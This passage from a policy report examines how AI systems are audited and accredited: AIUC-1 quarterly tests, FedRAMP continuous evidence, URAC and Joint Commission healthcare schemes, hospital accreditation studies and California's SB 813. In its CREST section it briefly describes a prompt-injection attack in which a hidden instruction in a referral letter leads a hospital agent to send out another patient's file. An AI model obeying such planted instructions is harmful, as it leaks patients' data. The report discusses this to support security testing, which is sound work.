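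Ongoing assessment depends on logs. For an agent, AIUC wants a record of inputs, outputs, tools used, permissions, and any human approvals. It advises against relying on a model's written reasoning, which may not match the steps the model actually took. The triage tool's log would need each patient's data, the score, and the version that produced it. It would also need the final diagnosis to show, for example, that a patient ranked at level four was having a heart attack. The hospital has the diagnosis, but the tool's maker usually doesn't.

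Access to data is therefore a problem for both the maker and the assessor. The maker needs diagnoses from the hospital, and the assessor needs logs from the maker and the hospital, along with permission to read patients' records. Journal of Accountancy's *A New Frontier* describes AI developers as rarely letting anyone check their proprietary software. An assessor that has to negotiate for each batch of logs can't audit continuously, so the contract has to settle access in advance.

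The two sides also need to agree on which changes call for a new check. AIUC's list includes a new model version or supplier, different instructions or safety filters, new tools or permissions, a new group of customers, and a serious incident. Some of these can happen without the maker deciding anything, as when a supplier updates the underlying model. AIUC prefers to retest only the affected parts if the company can show that the rest is unchanged. That is reasonable when an agent gains access to a calendar, but it works badly for a retrained model, because retraining can change the model's answers to any question.

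Somebody needs the power to act on a bad result. AIUC suggests recording whether a system is approved, conditionally approved, restricted, suspended, retired or due for reassessment. Suddenly suspending a hospital's system could be dangerous, since nurses may have come to rely on it. It might be better to require the maker to return to the last version that passed, but this works only if the maker still has that version ready to run.

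### AIUC-1's quarterly tests

AIUC launched its own standard for agents, AIUC-1, in 2025. It has more than 50 controls on security, safety, reliability and related subjects. Schellman was the first audit firm authorised to work with the standard. Under the arrangement it announced in February (Schellman, 2026), the audit firm collects evidence about the controls of the company seeking certification. AIUC runs the technical tests, which use thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents, and issues the certificate.

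An AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months, but only if the agent undergoes technical tests at least every three months, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from Fin, which holds one. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists harmful advice, bias, deception and answers outside the agent's permitted subjects among the things outsiders must test every quarter.

Quarterly testing is much more frequent than the yearly visits for ISO/IEC 42001, and it examines the agent's behaviour. But if an agent is updated every six weeks, quarterly tests would cover only about every second version. Fin estimates that certification takes roughly four to ten weeks, so an agent could change before its first certificate arrives.

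A test with thousands of scenarios may also have too few for each kind of failure to detect a small rise. If 3,000 scenarios were spread evenly over six kinds of failure, each kind would get 500. Comparing 500 results from one quarter with 500 from the next would reliably detect a rise from a 1% failure rate only if the new rate were nearly 4%.

Buyers may not see the quarterly results. Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the certificate reflects only the annual audit. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest retest and check which model versions the audit covered, and also notes that AIUC writes the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates, accredits the auditors and sells the insurance. That is a serious conflict of interest, though the insurance may also give AIUC a reason to keep testing properly,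 since its founders say AIUC would bear the losses on certified agents.

In October 2026, AIUC and the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, announced a joint offering that they called the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). According to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, it combines AIUC-1, including the quarterly retests, with SOC 2, an established type of report in which accountants examine a service company's controls. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI audits, but she warned that better methods can't guarantee credible results if the assessors lack expertise or independence.

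Certificate holders include Fin, Harvey, Cursor, Lovable and KPMG, so there is some demand. But AIUC does not seem to have published how many agents failed a quarterly test, or how many lost their certificates as a result. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether the retests find anything the annual audit missed.

### Weekly evidence for American government clouds

The nearest tested model comes from FedRAMP, the US government programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies. Under its new route, 20x, companies provide evidence that software can collect repeatedly, rather than documents prepared for an audit.

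The evidence relates to "key security indicators", security goals that a company has to show it meets. For example, an automated check might confirm every day that all administrators need a second proof of identity to log in. FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment*, the rules for a pilot, required companies to repeat automated checks at least every three or seven days, depending on the level of security, and checks that needed people at least every three months. If a check failed to run, the company had to treat that as a security weakness too.

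The pilot also changed the assessor's job. Assessors had to examine whether the company's checking process was effective and complete, and whether it accurately reported its coverage. They could not rely on screenshots or other static evidence, except to judge the process that produced it. They described their findings for each indicator but were not allowed to recommend approval or rejection, which was FedRAMP's decision.

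FedRAMP (2026) received 14 qualifying submissions in the pilot's second phase, which ran from November 2025 to the end of March. It approved the first group on 6 March and six more providers by late April. It reported that participants no longer had to rush to finish paperwork before an audit, and that automated checks fitted into companies' existing tools. But assessors were unsure how deeply to test. AI assessors could face the same problem, because experts disagree more about what to test in AI systems.

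FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) announced that the route became widely available in June. FedRAMP's (2026) permanent rules for what it calls Class C certification require at least two automated methods of checking each indicator. When a company applies, its own evidence must be no more than seven days old, and the outside assessment no more than three months old. If the assessment is between three and nine months old, an assessor may limit the review to changes made since then. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) still requires a full outside assessment at least once a year.

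| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 | FedRAMP 20x, Class C |
|---|---|---|---|
| What assessors examine | The company's management of AI | One agent and the controls around it | A cloud service's security |
| Outside audit | Yearly, with full renewal every three years | Yearly | Yearly |
| Checks between audits | The company's own | Technical tests every quarter | Automated checks by the company |
| Who decides on the certificate | The certifier | AIUC | FedRAMP |

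FedRAMP (2026) also lists providers on a public website. Since July, the site has shown each certified service's certification history and whether it is "In Remediation". A hospital could use a similar site for triage tools, because a certificate alone doesn't show that the maker is fixing a fault. FedRAMP released its new rules on 24 June and had updated them at least three times by mid-September, so a government body can revise its requirements about as fast as any private scheme.

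The evidence from FedRAMP is still limited. The programme announced its first full Class C certification under the new route only on 2 November 2026, and the pilot showed that companies can produce continuous evidence, but not that this prevents more breaches. FedRAMP will still stop accepting new certifications under the older route on 11 June 2027, and existing ones will last until at least the end of 2028.

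Security settings are also easier to check than an AI system's judgement. A program can quickly find out whether an administrator account requires a second proof of identity. It could also check some facts about the triage tool, such as which version each hospital is running and whether a clinician approved it, and it can rerun stored cases every night. But it can't tell whether today's patient was having a heart attack until a doctor has made the diagnosis. Kuch and Kirmes say that monitoring tools for complex models still need to be developed.

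### Cost, closeness and familiar tests

Frequent checks cost more, and the expense would be hardest on small companies. Testing nine versions a year on 2,300 cases each produces about 20,700 results. At ten minutes per result, grading them would take around 3,450 hours, or two doctors working full time for a year. A hospital chatbot might need that much work. The triage tool wouldn't, because software can compare its scores with known diagnoses at almost no cost, and the main expense is collecting the cases. A group of hospitals or a regulator could build one library of cases for all makers, which would also spare small companies a cost that might otherwise keep them out of the market.

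A more awkward problem is that an assessor who is there every week may become part of the team. Engineers will ask it how to fix what it finds, so the self-review problem in California's law would come up every month instead of once a year. FedRAMP seems to have become more relaxed about such advice. In its pilot, companies could take an assessor's advice unless this "might compromise" the objectivity of the assessment, and FedRAMP waived the related requirements of A2LA, an American accreditation body. The permanent rules bar advice only where it "is likely to compromise" objectivity. Participants in the pilot liked having assessors more involved, though critics would worry about that involvement.

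The best way to keep an assessment valid as the system changes is to divide the work as FedRAMP does. The company runs the frequent checks, the assessor returns to find out whether those checks can be trusted, and someone else decides whether to authorize the system. This keeps the assessor out of daily operations, but the company produces most of the evidence, so the assessor would have to rerun a random sample of the checks itself, preferably without notice.

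Companies may also tune their systems to the test, deliberately or not. If the triage tool's maker sees the same 800 records every six weeks, the tool's score can improve while its performance on real patients stays the same or gets worse. Changing all the records each time would prevent this but make versions harder to compare. An assessor could use one fixed set to compare versions and one fresh set that the maker has never seen. A growing gap between the two scores would suggest that the maker had adapted the tool to the fixed set. Finding fresh records for each assessment is expensive.

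### Checking the assessor as well

Accreditation in the strict sense provides only repeat checks of the assessor, though advocates sometimes present these as repeat checks of the system. ISO/IEC 17011 allows an accreditation to run for up to five years, normally with no more than two years between on-site assessments. A certifier could pass every visit while a client's triage tool got steadily worse between audits. Conversely, an automated test of the tool could run every night for years with wrong diagnoses in its case library, and an expert who visited the assessor might be the only person to notice.

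AIUC has started to check its auditors in practice as well as on paper. Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm, held provisional accreditation from the summer and gained full accreditation after AIUC watched it audit Cresta, which makes an AI platform for customer service. Sensiba's ability to collect evidence has therefore had some outside scrutiny. The accreditation does not provide the same scrutiny of AIUC's own technical tests, because AIUC is the accreditor.

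Assessors can also change how they work. UKAS's *Understanding AI in accredited conformity assessment* (2026) reminds accredited firms to report significant planned changes, including adopting AI, at the earliest opportunity. A firm has to describe the AI system, where it uses it and how much it relies on it, and UKAS may then reassess the firm. For example, if a certifier began using a language model to read its clients' complaint records, UKAS would want to know whether the model overlooked serious complaints. UKAS takes the same approach to assessors as the EU's rule on modified systems takes to AI systems.

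### Retesting old versions

The cheapest way to find out whether yearly checks are enough would be to test old versions of certified systems, which makers often keep. A government or an insurer could take 50 certified systems, run every version from the past year against the requirements in the original assessment, and count how many would have failed. If each system were updated every six weeks, there would be about 430 versions. Testing each one on 800 stored cases would take around 350,000 trials, which is feasible for tools whose answers software can grade.

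If hardly any versions failed, yearly visits would be enough for that kind of system, and more frequent testing would mostly waste money. If many failed, the release dates would show how many of the faults a quarterly test would have caught, and how long the others lasted. If the failures clustered after particular changes, such as a new model supplier, retesting after agreed types of change would probably work better than any fixed timetable.

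Retesting would miss faults caused by something outside the system, such as a change in the patients, so the study would also need hospitals' records of patient outcomes. Some makers may also be unable to rerun every version because a supplier has withdrawn the underlying model.

AIUC could help answer this sooner by publishing how many agents passed the annual audit and then failed a retest, and what had changed in between. FedRAMP will be able to compare the faults that companies' automated checks find with those that yearly assessors find. If the assessors keep finding serious faults that the automated checks missed for months, continuous evidence will have to supplement full audits rather than replace them.

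## Do schemes made for one sector work better than general ones?

Supporters of single-sector schemes expect people who know a field to write better requirements for it than a legislature or a committee that writes for every industry. For example, rerunning stored cases on a new version of the triage tool reveals a fault only if the cases suit the tool's job. A doctor choosing the cases would include people with diabetes, who can have a heart attack without chest pain, but an auditor who knows only management systems might not think to include them.

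Health care is a good place to test whether schemes made for one sector work better. The Joint Commission, founded in 1951, is the largest American accreditor of hospitals, and both it and URAC now have schemes for AI. Both bodies accredit organisations directly, rather than accrediting assessors.

### What URAC examines

URAC (2025) began selling its Health Care AI Accreditation in September 2025. Organisations can apply as users of AI, developers, or both. In *URAC Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare (AIHC) Accreditation*, URAC's chief executive, Shawn Griffin (2026), gave a council of American insurance legislators a list of the requirements.

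Every applicant has to meet 24 core requirements on subjects such as legal compliance, contracts, privacy, risk analysis, staff and leadership. Users of AI have to meet ten more, and developers have to meet a separate set of 14. A hospital with a triage tool, for example, would need a plan for managing it and would have to evaluate that plan every year. It would also have to test and monitor the tool on its own premises, verify that the tool suits its patients, train staff to interpret the scores, and disclose that it uses AI. The tool's developer would have to test it before release, deal with false findings and drift (a loss of accuracy as patients or medical practice change), and disclose the limits of its performance.

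URAC's check on whether the tool suits the hospital's patients is an advantage, because a certificate for the tool or its maker doesn't establish this. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor might raise the same question when reviewing the hospital's risk assessment, but URAC asks it of every user.

Much of the rest is less specific to medicine than the scheme's name suggests. Only two of the 24 core headings mention clinical work. Most of the others, such as business continuity, employment screening and a code of conduct, would be familiar at a bank.

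URAC warns that its accreditation confirms process and governance standards, and does not certify legal compliance or that an AI system is safe or effective. Yet Griffin promises in its slides that the accreditation helps hospitals demonstrate that their tools are "safe, ethical and effective". A hospital that had seen only the slides could easily overestimate what the accreditation certifies.

Griffin also argued that a national accreditor spares health organisations a patchwork of state laws. Thirty-eight states enacted AI measures in 2025, while URAC's requirements are the same in every state. But accredited organisations must still follow those laws, and URAC's first requirement is that applicants manage their compliance with them.

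### What changed at the first accredited companies

URAC (2026) announced the first three accredited organisations on 3 August. SandsRx, a specialty pharmacy, qualified as a user of AI. Guidehealth, which connects patients with care programmes, and RediMinds, a consulting firm whose AI supports a dispute resolution centre, each qualified as both a developer and a user.

RediMinds gave the most concrete account of what changed. Its founder, Madhu Reddiboina, said the process made the company look at how employees use AI day to day. It improved training on "shadow AI" (tools that staff use without approval), clarified what information employees may enter into public AI tools, and added disclosures. SandsRx's compliance chief said the company had strengthened how it evaluates and monitors AI, but gave no example.

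These companies have an interest in praising an accreditation they sought and can advertise, and their praise appeared in URAC's own press release. RediMinds' account is still believable, because the changes are modest and a company gains little by inventing them. But a law firm would benefit from the same changes, and none of them affects whether an AI system's answers are right. So the best early testimony is weak evidence that a scheme needs to be specific to health care.

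### The Joint Commission's version

In June 2025, the Joint Commission (2025) announced a partnership with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit founded by clinicians. Their guidance, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, followed in September and describes CHAI's work as adapting general AI frameworks to health care.

Some of the advice fits hospitals well. A hospital should ask a tool's maker how it tested the tool, and whether it will validate the tool on patients like the hospital's own. Staff should check tools that inform clinical decisions more often than tools that help with paperwork. Hospitals should also report AI errors confidentially to an independent organisation, so that others can learn from them. In American health care, Patient Safety Organizations already collect such reports, but a scheme for every industry could not assume that such a body exists.

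Digital Health Insights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026) reports that the certification based on this work opened in June 2026. It is voluntary, and Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* notes that applicants don't need the Joint Commission's ordinary accreditation. The five headings of its standards are governance, data, risk and bias, monitoring, and transparency and training. Confidential error reporting is not among them, so certified hospitals may not have to do it. CHAI has also published playbooks that show hospitals how to put these practices in place, which it developed with more than 100 health care organisations, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*.

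Like URAC, the Joint Commission does not certify AI products. It also lacks URAC's separate path for developers, so the triage tool's maker would have to look elsewhere. Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey hospital network, announced in July that it was the first health system to earn the certification. Its announcement listed what the Joint Commission had evaluated but mentioned no faults found or changes made as a result.

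### Do accredited hospitals have better results?

Neither AI scheme is old enough to have a track record, but hospital accreditation has a long one. American hospitals that want payment from Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, can either pay a private accreditor to inspect them or undergo a state inspection. Lam, Figueroa and colleagues compared patient outcomes in the two groups in *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (BMJ, 2018). Their data covered 4,400 hospitals, of which 3,337 were accredited, and about 4.2 million Medicare admissions in 2014.

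They counted deaths and readmissions within 30 days for 15 common medical conditions and six kinds of surgery. They compared hospitals in the same region and adjusted for patients' age, sex, poverty and other illnesses, and for each hospital's size, ownership, location and teaching status. Because they made four main comparisons, they divided the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance by four, to 1.25%.

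| Within 30 days | Accredited | State-inspected | *P* value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% | 0.03 |
| Deaths, surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% | 0.99 |
| Readmissions, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% | below 0.001 |
| Readmissions, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% | 0.75 |

Only the difference in medical readmissions passed the threshold. Patients rated accredited hospitals slightly lower, at 3.2 stars against 3.4. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did no better overall than those accredited by other private organizations. Lam and colleagues suggest that accreditors may have concentrated on hospitals' structures and processes rather than on patient outcomes. The new AI schemes have the same emphasis.

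The study is evidence that private accreditation is not clearly better than inspection by a public agency. It does not show that inspection is useless, since every hospital in it had some kind of inspection.

In *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus*, a column in the American College of Surgeons' bulletin, Pellegrini (2019) objected that the two groups were too different to compare. Of the state-inspected hospitals, 93% had fewer than 100 beds and none was a major teaching hospital. Large hospitals treat the sickest patients, and billing data contain no measure of how ill each patient was. Pellegrini also argued that the differences in outcomes matter, since 0.4 percentage points over roughly three million patients with medical conditions is 12,000 deaths.

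It is hard to hold both positions, because if the groups can't be compared, the 12,000 deaths can't be credited to accreditation either. Even if the study is taken at face value, its confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.1 to 0.8 points, or about 3,000 to 24,000 deaths.

### Why selection hides the effect

Hospitals choose whether to seek accreditation, and those that do may differ from the others in ways that no database records. These differences could produce a gap in death rates even if accreditation had no effect. Suppose 100 hospitals are well run and 10% of their patients die, while another 100 are badly run and 11% die. If 80 of the well-run hospitals and 40 of the badly run ones seek accreditation, the average death rate is 10.33% in the accredited group and 10.75% in the other. This gap of 0.4 points is the same as in the BMJ study.

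Selection can also hide a benefit. If the accredited hospitals' patients were sicker, with an expected death rate half a point higher, an observed death rate 0.4 points lower would mean a true gain of 0.9 points. Lam and colleagues adjusted for some differences between patients, but not for those they could not observe.

*Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared death rates at 1,984 hospitals during unannounced Joint Commission inspections with those in the surrounding weeks. Patients admitted during an inspection were less likely to die within 30 days, and death rates returned to their earlier level after the inspectors left. Staff were probably more careful while being watched, so the inspections themselves seem to have helped more than the accredited status that followed. This is an argument for including frequent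 unannounced checks in AI accreditation schemes.

### What the reviews found

*The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare* (Hussein, Pavlova and colleagues, 2021) is the most favourable of the larger reviews and covers 76 studies from 22 countries. Accreditation was associated with a better safety culture, better adherence to recommended procedures, greater efficiency and shorter stays. It was unrelated to readmissions and patient satisfaction, the results on deaths conflicted, and staff reported more stress. Only one of the 76 studies was a randomised trial, and one of the review's four authors works for Saudi Arabia's hospital accreditor.

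*Hospital accreditation* (Lewis and Hinchcliff, 2023) reviewed 33 earlier reviews and concluded that the impact of accreditation "remains poorly understood". Researchers struggle to separate its effects from those of other changes in a hospital at the same time, and they rarely compare its costs with its benefits. *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* found no significant overall gains and a possible, unexplained rise in deaths in hospital.

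Accreditation therefore seems to improve what accreditors check, but the evidence that it improves patient outcomes is mixed. If accredited, the triage tool would have good training records but might not miss fewer heart attacks.

Only one study comes close to comparing a sector's own scheme with a general standard. Kayfes (2026), in *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes*, compared 946 large hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission with 97 accredited by DNV, which also requires hospitals to meet ISO 9001, a quality management standard for organisations of any kind. The two groups showed no statistically significant difference on 23 of 24 measures. The Joint Commission group had a lower death rate from heart failure (11.1% against 11.7%), but chance would produce about one such result in 24 tests. The comparison was not adjusted for differences between the hospitals.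 DNV's scheme is also made for hospitals, so the result suggests only that adding a general standard made little difference on these measures.

Accreditors that specialise in one sector can still have conflicts of interest. In June 2026, the agency that runs Medicare issued a rule, effective in June 2027, that tightens its oversight of accreditors and addresses such conflicts, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services, Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* (2026). Some accreditors had sold consulting to the facilities they inspected or given them unauthorised notice of visits, according to *CMS Posts AO Oversight Final Rule with Comment* by CHAP, which is itself an accreditor.

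### Specialising by risk instead

CREST, a nonprofit that accredits cybersecurity firms, specialises in a kind of risk rather than an industry. Its new accreditation is for firms that test the security of AI systems. Tarre (2026) reports in *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms* that CREST assesses a firm's technical expertise, its testers' competence, its methods and tools, and the evidence behind its conclusions. This is closer to accreditation in the strict sense.

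The standard covers the whole system around a model, including the documents it looks up, its memory, its tools and the systems that act on its output. If a hospital's AI agent reads referral letters, an attacker could hide an instruction in a letter for the agent to send out another patient's file. A bank whose agent reads loan applications has much the same weakness, so one firm can usefully test both.

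CREST could move quickly because its community already had accredited testers. A firm must hold CREST's accreditation for penetration testing, in which testers attack a system with the owner's permission, or apply for it at the same time. If a firm already holds it, CREST doesn't have to assess the basics again. But the requirement may shut out a small laboratory that is very good at attacking language models and has never tested a corporate network.

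Dividing accreditation schemes by type of expertise may be more useful than dividing them by sector, since a hospital needs several types. A penetration tester probably wouldn't notice that a hospital's triage tool rates heart attacks in women as less urgent than they are, and a cardiologist might not think to look for hidden instructions.

### The price of a close fit

If every field and every risk gets its own scheme, a hospital and its suppliers may need many approvals. Some of them already overlap.

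| Scheme | Who holds it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Commission health data certification | Hospital | Secondary uses of patient data |
| Joint Commission AI certification | Health care organisation | How it manages its AI tools |
| URAC accreditation | User, developer or both | How it manages, builds or uses health care AI |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Any organisation | How it manages AI |
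| AIUC-1 certificate | Developer | One AI agent and the controls around it |
| CREST accreditation | Security testing firm | Its ability to test AI systems |

The Joint Commission's health data scheme, which includes the validation of algorithms, has been open to applications since the start of 2024, according to its *Responsible Use of Health Data Certification for Hospitals* (2023). A hospital could show the same records to the Joint Commission for both of the Commission's certificates, to URAC and to an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor, and each would charge to review them.

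Lewis and Hinchcliff report that accreditation burdens small organisations more than large ones, because much of the work doesn't shrink with the organisation. If preparing for one scheme took $50,000 of staff time, it would cost a 25-bed hospital $2,000 per bed and a 400-bed hospital $125. Small American hospitals can choose a state inspection instead, but a small AI company whose customers insist on a particular certificate has no such alternative.

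Sector-specific accreditation suits general-purpose models badly because they belong to no single sector. The same language model might draft discharge letters for a hospital, answer a bank's customers and mark homework for a school. URAC can examine the company that turned the model into a medical product, but that company may know little about how the supplier trained it. Accreditors in the three sectors might each ask the supplier the same questions, or each might assume that another had asked them. If the supplier updates the model, all three products change at once.

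### A common core with modules

Advocates of sector schemes can reply that a general scheme should cover what all organisations have in common, with a short module for what is particular to each field. URAC already works this way on a small scale. A company that both uses and develops AI meets 48 requirements (24 core, 10 for users and 14 for developers). Two separate accreditations would total 72 because each would include the core.

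A shared core avoids more repeated checks as the number of schemes grows. Suppose a supplier sells to five sectors, each with the same 24 core requirements and 14 of its own. The supplier would be checked against 190 requirements under five separate schemes, but only 94 if the core were checked once. This is only a rough guide to the work saved, because some requirements take much more work to check than others.

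The supplier saves the work only if all five schemes accept the same core assessment, and an accreditor that accepts someone else's assessment risks relying on a lax audit. Accreditation in the strict sense could help, because it is meant to show that another body's audits are competent. Accreditors also earn fees from the core assessment, which gives them a reason to keep doing it themselves.

Auditors can also miss faults when the core and the module are checked separately. A core auditor might confirm that the triage tool's maker tests every update, and a health auditor might confirm that its test cases include people with diabetes, without either checking that the latest update was tested on those cases. A single auditor whose colleagues had the right expertise would be less likely to miss this.

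A common core with additional assessment by each sector still seems the best arrangement for most uses of AI, and it covers general-purpose models. One assessor could check a model against the core requirements, and each sector would then check what its own companies had built on it.

### What would settle it

Denmark found a way to avoid selection bias when it made accreditation compulsory for general practices. The accreditation institute drew lots among municipalities to decide when each practice's turn came, so well-run practices could not volunteer early. *Accreditation in general practice in Denmark* (Andersen, Pedersen and colleagues, 2017) describes a plan to compare 604 practices due in 2016 with 648 due in 2018. Outcomes, such as the number of drugs prescribed to patients over 65, would come from national registers, so practices could not make their own results look better. Denmark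 ended the scheme after one round and moved to a different model, according to *The survey visit as a key evaluative event in accreditation*.

A health ministry could use the same method for AI by randomly giving hospitals that use triage tools either a health care scheme or a general one, with a third group waiting its turn. If general schemes left 4% of heart attacks ranked too low and health care schemes left 3%, an ordinary trial would need about 5,300 heart attacks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Patients in one hospital resemble each other, which makes each of them less informative. The usual correction multiplies the number by

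1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

where *m* is the number of heart attacks per hospital and *ρ* measures how alike they are. With 200 per hospital and a *ρ* of 0.01, the multiplier is about 3, so each group needs about 80 hospitals, or 240 in all. That is large but feasible for a national health service.

A quicker test would measure directly whether specialists notice more faults. Researchers could prepare the records of an imaginary hospital and plant 20 faults in them. Half would be general, such as an update that nobody approved, and half clinical, such as a triage tool tested only on adults but used for children. Teams of URAC reviewers and ISO/IEC 42001 auditors would then examine the same records, with an emergency doctor on some of the ISO/IEC 42001 teams. If the teams with a doctor found as many of the clinical faults as URAC's did, hospitals would need doctors on the audit team more than they need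 a separate scheme.

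## What legal weight should an independent assessment carry?

An assessment of the triage tool has only the legal force that a contract, a court or a statute gives it. If the tool ranks a heart attack as low priority and the patient's family sues the maker, a favourable report could be irrelevant or could nearly end the case. Legislators can decide which, and their decision also affects how much a maker will pay for a good report and how hard it will push the assessor to write one.

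| Legal tie, from weak to strong | What a company risks without a good assessment | Likely effect on the company | Likely effect on the assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pledge | Some reputation | Chooses a comfortable assessor and a narrow scope | Little reward for being strict |
| Buyer's requirement | A contract | Buys the cheapest certificate the buyer accepts | Is as strict as buyers can tell |
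| Evidence in court | An argument for its defence | Wants a good report and fears a bad one | May have to defend its methods to a judge |
| Legal presumption | Protection that certified rivals have | Will pay a lot for a certificate | Faces more pressure to pass clients |
| Required audit | A fine, if it has no audit at all | Has an audit, good or bad | Has guaranteed customers |
| Condition of sale | The whole market | Fixes faults, or fights the finding | Can stop a product, and takes the blame for mistakes |

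The order is rough, because a company can be required to have an audit and face no consequences if the result is bad. A legal presumption can decide a lawsuit even though it doesn't require anyone to be assessed.

### A pledge to hire outside auditors

On 29 September 2026 the White House released its Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had signed. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described the accord as voluntary. The name refers to AI in general, because an executive order of the same day told the government to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

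Each company promised to:

- monitor its models for dangerous abilities during training and use, and make sure they don't break into computer systems
- give an internal team the power to check that these controls work
- have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the controls as well
- appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and see that problems are fixed.

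The accord names no common auditor or testing method. Desai points out that it also leaves open who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour. Desai's firm sells accredited assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the accord's wording supports the criticism. The passages in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) specify only "an independent external auditor or evaluator", whose reports go to the company's own board.

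Six large companies accepted outside audits in principle without waiting for Congress, and their accord acknowledges that "it may make sense to codify these steps". An Illinois law could also give the pledge some force, because from 2027 it will prohibit materially false statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk. A large developer that falsely announced that it had kept the accord might therefore be fined, but one that simply ignored the accord would not.

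### Turning a principle into a requirement

Ethical codes share the accord's main weakness, because an auditor can't check whether a system is "fair" until somebody defines the word. To turn "the triage tool should treat men and women fairly" into a requirement, somebody has to choose which errors to count, how to compare the two groups, how large a difference to allow and which patient records to use.

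Each choice can change the verdict. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women arrive with chest pain, and 200 of the men and 100 of the women are having a heart attack. The tool misses 10% of the heart attacks in each group, so it correctly rates 180 men and 90 women as urgent. In each group, 60% of the patients it rates as urgent are having a heart attack. It therefore also rated as urgent 120 men and 60 women who were not having one, which is 15% of the men without a heart attack but about 7% of the women without one.

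The tool treats men and women equally on missed heart attacks and on the reliability of an urgent rating, but healthy men get more than twice as many false alarms. Better engineering can't remove the conflict entirely. The false alarm rate equals

*h*/(1 − *h*) × (1 − *m*)(1 − *r*)/*r*

where *h* is the share of patients having a heart attack, *m* is the share of heart attacks missed and *r* is the share of urgent ratings that are correct. If *m* and *r* are the same for both groups and *h* is not, the false alarm rates have to differ, unless the tool raises no false alarms at all.

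The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis for legislators, recounts a well-known dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether offenders will commit another crime. The news organisation ProPublica found that, on the tool's separate score for violent crime, Black people were 77% more likely than white people to get a higher risk rating, even after controlling for age, gender, earlier crimes and whether they had reoffended. The tool's maker replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both could be right, so an auditor with only the word "fair" to work from could have passed or failed the tool.

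A measurable requirement makes it possible to catch a company breaking it. But choosing the measure requires a moral judgment, and a certificate showing only that a system passed hides that judgment. The measure can also favor a worse system. If a rule requires equal miss rates for men and women, a triage tool that misses 10% of heart attacks in each group passes, while one that misses 2% in men and 4% in women fails, even though it is safer for both groups.

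A checklist also covers only the faults its writers expected. In 2020, Twitter users noticed that the site's photo-cropping tool favoured white faces over Black ones and women over men, and the company later confirmed it. A principle of fair treatment would have covered that fault from the start, though nobody would have been testing for it. A company that adopts a code should therefore keep the broad principle and its complaints process alongside the measurable requirements.

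A legislature can also make a company's own safety rules binding. California, New York and Illinois all require the largest AI developers to publish a "frontier AI framework", a document on how they manage catastrophic risks. In Illinois, a company that breaks its own framework can be fined. This gives an auditor something definite to check, but it also gives the company a reason to keep its framework vague.

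### What a buyer can insist on

Without waiting for legislators, a hospital can write into its contract that an accredited assessor must test the triage tool every quarter and that the maker must hand over the full report. The contract can also let the hospital cancel if the tool misses more than 2% of heart attacks. Desai says buyers should find out who did the assessment, whether they had the right expertise, which safeguards they examined and what they left out.

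Large buyers can get such terms more easily than small ones. A clinic that buys a standard product usually has to accept the maker's contract, so it benefits from other buyers' stricter demands only if the maker sells everyone the same version.

Legally required audits can also help buyers whom the law does not regulate. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) expects the state's audits to change contracts with AI suppliers and the checks businesses make before buying. However, DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) leaves open how far the published reports will affect companies that build products on the audited models.

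### How California's presumption became a piece of evidence

SB 813, a bill by the state senator Jerry McNerney, originally offered a much larger reward for assessment than it did in the end. According to the legislative summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the Attorney General would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year terms. Each would have needed a plan for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons, "malign persuasion" and models that act on their own or escape. It would have certified AI models and applications, and withdrawn certification from those that no longer met its requirements.

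If a certified product then injured someone or damaged property, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care. The plaintiff could have rebutted this presumption with evidence.

McNerney dropped the presumption when he rewrote the bill around a state commission that would designate independent verification organisations (IVOs). By June 2026 the bill called for the commission to write two tiers of standards, one for compliance with state law and an "advanced" one for systems that went well beyond what the law required. IVOs would have been auditors qualified to apply the advanced tier.

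The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven commissioners could know enough about health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. It also asked whether the standards would be advisory or would become binding in practice without the normal rulemaking process. TechNet, a technology trade association, feared that requirements would conflict between states, since Ohio and Connecticut had their own proposals. At the committee stage in July, McNerney accepted amendments, including one on lawsuits.

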